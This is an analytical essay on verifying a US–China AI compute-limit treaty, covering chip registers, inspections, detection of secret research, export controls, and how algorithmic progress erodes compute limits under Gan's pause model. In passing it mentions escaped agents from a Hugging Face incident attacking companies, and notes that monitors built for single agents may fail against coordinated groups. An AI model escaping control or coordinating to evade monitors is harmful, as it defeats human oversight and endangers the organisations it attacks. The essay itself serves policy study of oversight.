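| 1,000 | About 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | About 4 months | Probably difficult |
| 16 | About 2 years | Very difficult |

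The largest clusters could break the limit fastest, but they are also the easiest to find because they use too much power and land to hide. Intelligence agencies probably already know where they are. To find smaller clusters, governments can require owners to report them, trace sales records and interview the technicians who build data centres. Foreign inspectors would watch the search, since a government might not search thoroughly for its own secret project.

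Each country would then update a register of its chips, with serial numbers, at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors had seen them destroyed. The draft forbids an owner from splitting, say, 1,000 chips among 63 sites of no more than 16 each, and its ban on research into scattered training is meant to keep such a network from working well.

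New chips are easier to follow because so few companies can make them. TSMC of Taiwan makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. Inspectors could track each chip from the factory to a declared site. Taiwan's status complicates this, but Taiwan already accepts nuclear inspections without belonging to the nuclear treaty, through an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Inspectors would also need to cover China's own chip industry.

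A rival would learn from a complete register how much computing power a country has and where to aim missiles. Those who run military and intelligence sites would object most. The draft lets these sites rely more on automated checks and admit foreign inspectors less often, though other states would then be somewhat less confident that the limit was being kept.

### Checking what the chips are doing

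At a declared site, inspectors have to distinguish training from inference (running a finished model). With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference, so inspectors could require slow cables that would let a site serve customers but not train a large model. Reinforcement learning blurs the distinction because much of that training consists of the model generating attempts, which is itself inference.

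Operators would also declare what jobs their chips run, and inspectors would rerun some of those jobs to see whether the results match. Suppose a site declares 10,000 jobs and falsifies 50 of the declarations. If inspectors rerun 200 jobs at random, they have about a 64% chance of catching at least one false declaration. If they rerun 600, the chance is about 95%. Random checks can therefore work well against repeated cheating, but only on chips that inspectors know about.

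Power meters, network sensors and sealed cameras would show whether the chips' activity matches the declarations. They reveal how busy a site is but little about its work. Rerunning a job reveals much more, because inspectors need its code and data. The draft gives inspectors supervised access to the material for a monitored training run but forbids them from removing data.

Monitoring equipment inside the chips could eventually replace many of the inspectors. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that a version secure against capable states would take two to five years to develop, though weaker versions might be ready in months. Fitting it to chips that inspectors had already located might take another year or two. Until then, inspectors would have to be on site, and operators would have to switch off any chips the inspectors could not check.

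One of the draft's assumptions is out of date. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues thought that existing models were not obviously capable enough to contribute much to AI research, so inspectors could concentrate on training. A year later Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development. If the two governments signed the treaty now, they would also have to stop people from using existing models for forbidden research. Inspectors would have to monitor the models' prompts and outputs, which is far more intrusive than metering power.

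### Detecting forbidden research

Research is much harder to find than a data centre. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) reports that about half of the Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 improvements that Barnett studied took less computing power to develop than 8 H100s can supply. Eight H100s is half of what the draft treaty lets anyone own without inspection, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

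Researchers still need bigger experiments to learn which ideas work at scale, because many don't. The treaty can take advantage of this by having inspectors review the code of every monitored training run and allow only techniques on an approved list. A secret team might find a better algorithm on eight chips, but could not use it in a known data centre without showing it to inspectors.

Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem. The best way to find one is probably through the people who work there. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers matter to frontier AI, few enough for governments to interview many of them and notice when some disappear from public work. Scher suggests offering informants anonymity, asylum for their families and perhaps money. The US financial regulator already pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid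 out more than $2 billion since 2010.

AI will make insider reports a less reliable way to detect secret projects. Suppose each member of a secret project has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. With 200 members, the chance that at least one reports it is about 87%. If AI agents do most of the work and only five people know about the project, that chance falls to about 5%.

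Scher lists 28 methods, and the table below covers the most important. The readiness ratings follow Scher's account, but the descriptions of what each method would reveal are partly inferred from how the method works.

| Method | Readiness | What it would reveal about legitimate work |
|---|---|---|
| Protected channels for whistleblowers | Works now | Little beyond the violation |
| Ordinary intelligence gathering | Works now | Whatever the spies find |
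| Interviews with researchers | Works now | Possibly an employer's methods, though the home government can sit in |
| Signed statements from several employees | Works now, but weak against a determined state | Almost nothing |
| AI review of a company's code | Needs proof that it covers all the code and that nobody can fool it | Only a verdict, if it works as intended |
| Monitoring what models are asked and answer | Companies do it now, but cannot yet prove to outsiders that it is complete | Customers' conversations, whenever a person checks an alarm |
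| Checking training data | Needs research | Some of a company's most valuable data |
| Chips that run only approved models | Needs research | Which models a site uses |

The methods that work now mostly depend on people and give away few technical secrets. They are best at finding large conspiracies. The methods that could catch a handful of people using many AI agents mostly still need to be developed, and a rival could use several of them to spy. Governments could pay for their development before agreeing on any limit. A reviewing model that both sides trust would be especially valuable, because it could read secret code and report only whether the code breaks the rules.

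Scher also expects a ban to work partly even if violations go undetected, because most researchers and investors obey the law. The paper includes an informal guess that work on frontier AI would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level. That seems plausible for companies, but it gives little reassurance about a government running its own secret project.

### Responding to a violation

Under the draft, a country that suspects another of a violation asks it for an explanation. The other country must acknowledge the request within 36 hours and answer within five days. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the Executive Council can order a challenge inspection, and inspectors must get into the site within 24 hours.

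However, the council has to approve each inspection by consensus, and the United States and China both sit on it, so the treaty as written would let either veto an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives countries no right to refuse such inspections, although no member has ever demanded one. A veto would at least arouse suspicion, and both countries would continue to gather their own intelligence. But a treaty that relies on distrustful rivals to check each other should not let either one block inspections of itself.

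Penalties start with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, members could sabotage a project with a cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its data centre. They would have to explain the attack publicly and stop once the danger had passed, and other members would agree not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues cite the strikes by Israel and the United States on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent. The threat of attack is credible against a small country, but much less so against China or the United States, which both have nuclear weapons.

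Between those two, the penalty most likely to deter a breach is that the other side would resume its own training. How well this works depends on how quickly a cheater can get ahead. By the arithmetic in the table of cluster sizes, a country that expelled the inspectors could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations on 100,000 H100s in about 12 days, if its data and methods were ready. Scher and colleagues considered destroying the chips and their factories, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose to keep the chips for their benefits and to rely on countries to notice a breakout and act quickly.

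### Two nuclear precedents

Nuclear safeguards are a good model for inspecting data centres. Uranium can fuel a power station or a bomb, just as AI chips can serve customers or train a forbidden model, so the IAEA checks how countries use it. The agency monitors more than 700 facilities with some 1,400 cameras, 400 sensors and 23,000 seals. Countries that accept inspections get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the draft treaty would give members access to AI chips on similar terms.

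Safeguards are less helpful as a political model. The recognised nuclear powers wrote the rules mainly for everyone else, while an AI treaty would put inspectors in the most valuable sites of the two strongest countries. Rivals have accepted something like this before. Under the START I treaty of 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their strategic weapons were and allowed each other on-site inspections. A second difference is that the Non-Proliferation Treaty has survived failures that Scher and colleagues think an AI treaty could not. India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons outside it, and North Korea did so after leaving.

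The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 is a closer match in one respect, because it set a single number. It limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, much as the draft treaty limits training to 10²⁴ operations. But instruments in other countries can detect the shaking from an underground explosion, even if experts argue about its exact size, while a training run gives off no such signal. From outside, a data centre training a forbidden model can look much like one serving customers. Governments that want a compute limit therefore cannot rely on watching from a distance, as the test ban did, and need inspectors inside the buildings.

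### Washington and Beijing at the end of 2026

Neither government has accepted a limit on capability. The day after Amodei called for a slowdown in September, President Trump blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces". He said some guardrails were possible but named none (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He also called the danger a hoax and wrote that the only safeguard the country needs is a "strong and smart" president (The Straits Times, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*).

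Beijing dismissed the calls as fearmongering from a "Cold War playbook". TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* notes that Amodei's essay had warned that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the United States and the world. He also wanted democratic countries to coordinate their standards and to negotiate with authoritarian powers such as China. Chinese officials could easily read that as a plan to keep China behind, so their reaction is poor evidence of how they would treat an offer that bound both countries equally.

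At a Washington summit that ended on 25 September, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) likens the channel to the nuclear hotline. The two leaders also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Before the summit, Trump said that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too. AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that Xi said AI must always remain under human control.

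In November, before another summit in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China expected to share good practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. Bessent added that this would not affect the race for AI supremacy.

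A hotline could help control an incident like the one at Hugging Face. If hundreds of escaped agents attacked Chinese companies from American servers, Beijing would have to decide quickly whether the attack was accidental or deliberate. The two governments could also use the hotline to make the requests for explanation that a treaty would need. Scher and colleagues expect an agreement to grow in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. Shared testing methods would be a reasonable first stage, although both governments could adopt all of these measures, including the hotline, and still race.

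### Whether export controls help or hinder a deal

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China for years. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, it tightened the rules to stop Chinese companies from renting the best American chips in other countries. Exporters now need licences to ship these chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, though companies headquartered in the United States are exempt, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) list the new curbs among the strains on the two countries' détente.

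Export controls could make an agreement easier. They reduce the number of chips in China that inspectors would have to find, and licences leave records of where chips go. They also allow the United States to offer China chips in return for inspections. Scher and colleagues' treaty relies on the same exchange, letting members buy chips and generally denying them to everyone else.

Export controls could also make a treaty harder to agree and verify. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent said China has ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chips it can buy under licence, because it is trying to build its own supply. He thinks China is probably many years behind, but if it catches up, the United States will lose its bargaining power and inspectors will have a second chip industry to track. Controls also encourage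 smuggling, which creates hidden stocks that inspectors have to find, and they strengthen the suspicion in Beijing that American talk of safety is about staying ahead.

The controls probably help most while China still wants American chips and the United States is willing to trade access for inspections. Washington does not seem to be planning such a trade. Head Topics reports that Trump has suggested letting Nvidia sell China its Blackwell chips after two or three years, when newer models have overtaken them. He did not mention inspections, so the United States might give up its best leverage and get no verification in return.

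### Whether a slower America lets China catch up

Trump objects that China would use a slowdown to catch up. Bessent's related objection is that the American lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, which he says people are already using in cyberattacks. Scher and colleagues' six-month estimate suggests that a long American pause would use up the lead.

The AI Futures Project replies that slower American progress would slow China too. Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil, and the models and algorithms that thieves could steal would be less advanced. How much this helps depends on how much of China's progress comes from copying.

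Suppose, as an invented example, that American capability is 6 units ahead and both countries improve by 1 unit a month. If China's progress does not depend on copying, it catches up six months after an American pause begins. Now suppose that China's monthly unit is made up of 0.4 units from its own research and 0.6 from copying, and that the copying adds 0.1 units a month for each unit of the American lead. As the lead shrinks there is less to copy, so China needs about nine months to catch up. If better security halved the rate of copying, it would need about eleven.

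The reply is stronger if the United States slows down without stopping. If American progress fell to 0.5 units a month, China would never catch up in this example, because its own research adds only 0.4. The lead would shrink towards 1 unit, and Chinese progress would also slow to about 0.5. But if China's own research added 0.8 units and copying only 0.2, China would overtake the slower United States in about 15 months.

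So the United States can slow down alone and stay ahead only while it still improves faster than China could without copying. Nobody outside the Chinese companies has a good estimate of how fast that is. Chip controls slow China's own research, and better security at American companies reduces what China can add by theft. A full pause would eventually give up the lead in every version of the example. But in the version where China's own research adds 0.4 units a month, the world's best model would improve at less than half the old speed after China took the lead. That would give people who work on AI control more time, although the most capable models would then be in China, where American regulators and evaluators have no authority.

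## How long a limit lasts as algorithms and chips improve

The draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations would stay fixed while researchers learned to train more capable models with the same number of operations. Scher and colleagues expect models at the limit to be more capable, potentially much more, by the time such a treaty takes effect. A limit on training compute therefore slows the growth of capability but does not stop it.

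### The arithmetic of erosion

Algorithmic efficiency is the capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute. Suppose it improves by a factor of g each year. After t years, a run of 10²⁴ operations is worth 10²⁴ × gᵗ operations by today's methods. It matches a run of 10²⁶ operations by today's methods after

t = ln 100 / ln g

years. If efficiency rises sixfold a year, that takes about 2.6 years. If limits on research cut the gain to twofold a year, it takes about 6.6.

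The sixfold figure comes from Ho and colleagues, who used the capability scale they had built from benchmark results. They assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, because models in one generation share the same methods. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

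On the same scale, a hundredfold increase in compute adds about 0.77 points, slightly more than the gap between GPT-4o (1.77) and o3 (2.51). Under a fixed compute limit, better algorithms would produce that much progress in 2.6 years. The best models gained about 0.55 points a year, about 0.3 of that from better algorithms, so freezing training compute would have removed a little less than half of the growth. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes an even larger share of overall progress to algorithms, perhaps 60% to 80%.

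These estimates are very uncertain. The three Llama generations give yearly gains of about fivefold, fourfold and twentyfold, and the full range runs from no gain to fiftyfold. The data also end in 2025, before the recent acceleration at Anthropic. If algorithmic progress became twice as fast, a year would bring two years' worth of gains, or 36-fold instead of sixfold. METR found that Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast, so this is possible, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) warns that much of the unpublished evidence has several plausible interpretations.

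| Yearly gain in efficiency | Basis | Time until 10²⁴ operations match today's 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Assumed effect of research limits | 6.6 years |
| 2.8-fold | An earlier estimate for 2012–2023 | 4.4 years |
| 6-fold | Central estimate from 2025 | 2.6 years |
| 36-fold | The central estimate at double the pace | 1.3 years |
| 50-fold | Top of the 2025 range | 1.2 years |

### Whether better algorithms need bigger experiments

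Ho and colleagues assume that a new method saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one. They lacked the data to test this. If the savings are larger in large runs, a compute limit blocks part of the gain and lasts longer than the table suggests.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found evidence that some algorithmic improvements save proportionally more compute at larger scales. They trained small language models, changed one component at a time and measured how much compute each change saved. Most changes saved less than half. The big exception was the switch from LSTMs, an older type of network, to transformers, the type behind today's language models. Transformers were about 8 times as efficient when the performance target was easy and 29 times as efficient when it was harder. Extrapolating to 2023 compute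 budgets gives an advantage of several hundredfold.

One study could account for a 2.1-fold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency between 2012 and 2023, compared with an earlier estimate of 2.8-fold. It concludes that a limit on compute could slow algorithmic progress because developers could not use methods that help only in large training runs. They might not discover these methods either, because a method can look unimpressive in a small test.

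The study is weaker evidence about a limit of 10²⁴ operations, because its experiments were far smaller. Its largest model had 29 million parameters (adjustable numbers), and it leaves out reinforcement learning. And developers already have the transformer, so the open question is whether the next important method will need runs above the limit.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks measured efficiency gains only slightly overstate the gains at fixed compute. He guesses that companies compare each new model with one from a few months or a year before, and training compute does not grow much in that time. In his invented example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The older methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the new model, so efficiency seems to have risen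 3.3-fold. If the company uses the new methods with only 10²⁵ operations, the older methods need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match the result, so the gain at fixed compute is 2.5-fold. At that rate, a hundredfold gain would take 5 years instead of 3.8. Davidson asks companies to run this comparison on their real models and publish the result, which could settle the question.

A cap on research compute is meant to reduce the yearly gain directly. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) favor a broad definition of capability work, because they think missing real capability research is much worse than restricting some harmless work. They treat activities that need little computing power as negligible, which may be a mistake over several years, since many of the improvements Barnett studied needed only a handful of chips. Nobody has measured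 how far such a cap would reduce the yearly gain, so the twofold figure is only an assumption.

### What Anthropic's disclosure changes

Estimates of how long a limit lasts also depend on how much compute today's best models need. Anthropic disclosed a figure of 10²⁶ operations for most of its 2026 Claude models, but this is only an upper bound, and IT之家 reports that Kaplan says many took much less. The count includes reinforcement learning, as backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. If a strong model took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the treaty's limit would be a thirtieth of that, and sixfold yearly gains would close the gap in 1.9 years.

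backslashN thinks this is very bad news for agreements that rely on tracking compute. Plan A would make algorithmic discoveries public, on the assumption that inspectors watch every cluster large enough to exploit them. If frontier models need less compute than the planners thought, smaller hidden clusters become dangerous sooner. Another commenter concluded that the pause could not last as long as planned.

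Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" does not rule out the strongest models having used more. He guesses that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that newer methods are about three times as efficient, so a developer would still need 10²⁶ operations to match it. These are an outsider's guesses, but he is right that the disclosure gives no figure for Anthropic's best model.

Even with Nesov's higher figure, hidden clusters become more dangerous over time. A secret cluster of 1,000 H100s would need a little over three years to perform 10²⁶ operations. After one year of sixfold progress, it could train an equally capable model in just over six months, and after two years, in about a month. Inspectors could safely miss such a cluster at the start of an agreement, but they would have to find it later.

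Lowering the threshold as methods improve can offset a few years of fast algorithmic progress, but not decades of it. To offset a sixfold yearly gain, the treaty's limit would have to fall from 10²⁴ operations to about 1.7 × 10²³ after one year and 2.8 × 10²² after two. After 2.6 years it would reach 10²², the level at which monitoring now begins. If the monitoring threshold fell in proportion, it would then be 10²⁰ operations. A single H100 can perform that many in about 28 hours, so inspectors would have to approve jobs that a student could run over a weekend.

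### Other ways capability grows under a fixed limit

Cheaper chips let more people afford to break a limit on the number of operations, even though the limit itself stays the same. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that chips improve about 32-fold over ten years under Moore's law. At that rate, the computing power that the draft treaty exempts from inspection would fall in price from about $500,000 in 2025 to about $16,000 in 2035. The world's total supply of computing power has grown much faster because companies also make more chips. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) puts that growth at roughly a thousandfold since the start of 2022.

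Developers can also let a finished model reason for longer. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have, though reasoning models cost much more to run. If ordinary algorithmic progress is sixfold a year, that gain equals about 15 months of it.

A cap on each model's capability does not limit how many copies work together. A company that can run 30,000 agents today can run 120,000 in a year if its computing power doubles every six months, even if the model never changes. Hundreds of agents working together may find an attack that one would miss, so monitors built for single agents may fail against a group.

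Distillation also gets around a compute limit, because the copy benefits from the compute that went into the stronger model. Dwarkesh Patel's *What I learned this week* supposes that copying a frontier model takes a trillion tokens of its output, which would cost $25 million at Opus 4.6's price of $25 per million tokens. Patel says he has no idea whether a trillion is the right number.

According to an IFP estimate reported by ChinaTalk, the leading American companies have about 16 times as much AI computing power as the Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. Chinese companies recover about 6.5 months of that by copying through distillation. ChinaTalk thinks the full benefit of following closely is somewhat larger, because followers can also buy training data and practice tasks for much less once these are a few months old.

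American companies have begun hiding their models' reasoning and blocking suspicious customers to make copying harder. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that these measures have cut the data copiers collect by 90–99%. But resellers can pass on access under other names, and a model can learn to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, an answer and a short summary. A coding agent's actions are especially hard to hide because the agent edits files and runs tests on the customer's own computer.

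Distillation does less damage when a limit binds every leading developer, because followers run out of new material to copy. Similarly, ChinaTalk argues that if American companies held their models back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of new models to learn from.

Models with published weights are the hardest case, because anyone can download them, modify them and use them to train other models, and no company can stop this by blocking an account. The draft treaty allows up to 10²³ operations of further training on such older models. If training becomes six times more efficient each year, 10²³ operations would achieve as much after 2.6 years as 10²⁵ do today.

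Regulators could tighten other rules to compensate, but each would restrict legitimate work.

| Source of growth | What regulators could tighten | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms | Lower compute thresholds, stricter research limits | More inspections, less useful research |
| Cheaper chips | A smaller exempt cluster, limits on chip production | Burdens on universities and small firms, scarcer computing power |
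| Longer reasoning | A cap on computation per task | Worse results on hard problems such as drug discovery |
| More copies | A cap on how many agents may work together | Slower large projects, and inspectors who can see how agents communicate |
| Copied outputs | Identity checks, and counting the teacher's compute towards the student's limit | Lost customers and less privacy |
| Published weights | A ban on publishing stronger models | Outside researchers lose models they can study from the inside |

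The last rule has to take effect before a developer publishes a model's weights, because regulators cannot tighten control over weights that people have already downloaded. Most of the other rules can wait for evidence that a loophole matters.

### Gan's model of a pause between two countries

A pause can also become harder to maintain while both countries keep to it. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) models a leader and a follower that agree to stop capability research while continuing safety research. The follower starts six months behind. At first, 81% of its progress comes from copying the leader and the rest from its own research. If only the leader stopped, the follower would take 12 months to close the six-month gap, because it would have less to copy as the gap narrowed.

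The two governments make their choices at a review date. The leader proposes a level of monitoring, and the follower accepts or refuses. If the follower refuses, both race. If it accepts, both pay for the monitoring, and each then decides whether to pause or secretly advance. If monitors catch a secret advance in time, the other country can restart its own programme or keep waiting. The table lists the leader's payoff first. The payoffs leave out the cost of monitoring and apply when nobody catches a secret advance in time.

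| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **Leader advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

Gan calculates these payoffs from assumed values. Survival is worth 1 point to a country and full strategic control another 4, which the two countries share equally unless one pulls decisively ahead. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Pausing subtracts 0.2 points, so a mutual pause gives each country 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. As in the two-company example, each country does better by advancing unless something deters it.

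Monitoring can deter it. Let m be the average number of times a month that monitors would discover a secret advance, and w the number of months in which the other country can still respond. The cheater escapes discovery with probability e^(−mw) and gets 3.2. If monitors catch it in time, the other country restarts and both get 1.0. The threat to restart is believable, because 1.0 is better than the 0.6 a country gets by waiting. Cheating does not pay if

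1.0 + 2.2 × e^(−mw) ≤ 2.5

which requires m to be at least 0.383/w. But each country pays 27 × m for the monitoring and would rather race if cooperation left it with less than 1.0, so m can be at most 1.5/27, or 0.056. Both conditions hold only if the response time is at least 6.9 months. More generally, Gan finds that cooperation can hold if neither country has to spend more on monitoring than the agreement is worth to it. It is not guaranteed even then, since two countries that expect each other to cheat will both cheat.

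### Why a pause gives countries less time to respond

Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause. Quadrupling the compute doubles the speed of research, so a secret programme that starts a year into the pause can do research twice as fast as one that starts on the first day. It closes the same gap sooner, which leaves the other country less time to discover the programme and respond. That country therefore needs more intensive monitoring.

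| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Discoveries per month needed to deter it | Value of cooperation after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. The agreement stops working after month 18.9.

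The agreement lasts longer, until month 25.5, if the follower also agrees to do as much safety research as the leader and inspectors verify this, because cooperation becomes safer and therefore more valuable. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement works until month 31.8. By then, so little of the planned 36-month pause remains that a cheater could no longer catch up before the leader restarted on schedule. The model stops applying at that point, so month 31.8 is not when cooperation fails.

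A third remedy would be to stop computing power from growing. If the follower's research capacity stayed constant during the pause, the time it needed to catch up would not shrink. Limits on chip production would therefore help even if inspectors could track every chip.

### How much the dates depend on Gan's assumptions

Gan presents the numbers as an illustration and tests many alternatives. Several move the last workable date a long way.

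| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation works |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| AI needs 36 months instead of 18 to go from automating coding to outperforming top experts | 19.1 |
| Compute doubles every 3 months instead of 6 | 10.9 |
| Restarting takes 2 months | 10.9 |
| The leader would win 60% of control in a race instead of 50% | 2.9 |
| Copying supplies 41% of the follower's early progress instead of 81% | 2.5 |
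| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader, but no copying | Never |

The share of progress that comes from copying matters a great deal, but Gan inferred it from assumptions about the lead and the catch-up time and did not measure it. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies would be 13 to 14 months behind without help from American progress, compared with 6 to 7 months now. This suggests that they could keep pace through their own research, though from further behind, and that this research may be stronger than Gan assumes. The two estimates measure different things, but if ChinaTalk is right, an agreement may have much less time than 18.9 months.

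Gan's game also assumes lower risks than the rest of the model, where a race has an 80% chance of catastrophe. At 80%, the leader would at first rather wait than restart the race, so the follower could ignore its threat to do so. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous and the threat more believable. As a result, cooperation at the 80% figure works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

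The agreement also probably looks more fragile than it is because the game assumes a breakout is decisive once the follower passes the paused leader. In the underlying model, a leader that waited out the full 36 months would still reach the final stage of AI first, at month 39.6. A breakout is therefore decisive only if a temporary lead is itself valuable, for example because a country could use it to disable its rival's programme.

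The standard of deterrence may matter more than any of these choices. At the minimum level of monitoring, a cheater has a 32% chance of being discovered within the response time. That makes cheating unprofitable on average, but a government that tried anyway would succeed about two times in three. Even if the two countries spent their entire gain from cooperation on monitoring at the start, a breakout by the follower would have about a 50% chance of not being discovered in time. Cutting that chance to 10% would take about 3.5 times as much monitoring as either country would pay for. Governments that fear a single breakout could end in catastrophe would not sign unless monitoring were much cheaper than Gan assumes.

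The exact dates are therefore not very reliable. The finding that response time shrinks is more reliable, because it assumes only that computing power keeps growing and that a rival can do some research of its own. Gains in algorithmic efficiency would make response time shrink faster. Gan leaves them out because both countries stop capability research during the pause, but a secret team or researchers in other countries might continue.

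### Compared with the time hardening needs

The erosion of a limit hardly matters for the delays that companies have tried so far. With sixfold yearly progress, a fixed amount of compute becomes about 23% more effective during a six-week delay.

How long a limit lasts matters for the extra year or two that Amodei wants for alignment work. If progress is sixfold a year, a fixed amount of compute becomes equivalent to 36 times as much after two years. A limit set at today's frontier would then allow large advances, while one set a hundredfold lower would still leave some margin. In Gan's main example, a pause between two countries lasts long enough for one year of work but not two. With verified safety research on both sides, it lasts just long enough for two.

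Plan A's late hold lasts five years, longer than cooperation lasts in any version of Gan's 36-month pause. Over five years, compute would become 32 times as effective if it improved twofold each year, and nearly 7,800 times as effective if it improved sixfold. The planners would therefore need to limit research strictly from the start and, before the response time became too short, either make monitoring cheaper or stop computing power from growing. The two governments could also renegotiate at each review, an option Gan's model leaves out.

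Scher and colleagues think a halt might have to last for decades. A hundredfold margin would last twenty years only if algorithmic efficiency rose by no more than about 26% a year. Gundlach and colleagues found the slowest progress in very small training runs, and even there efficiency rose by roughly a third a year.
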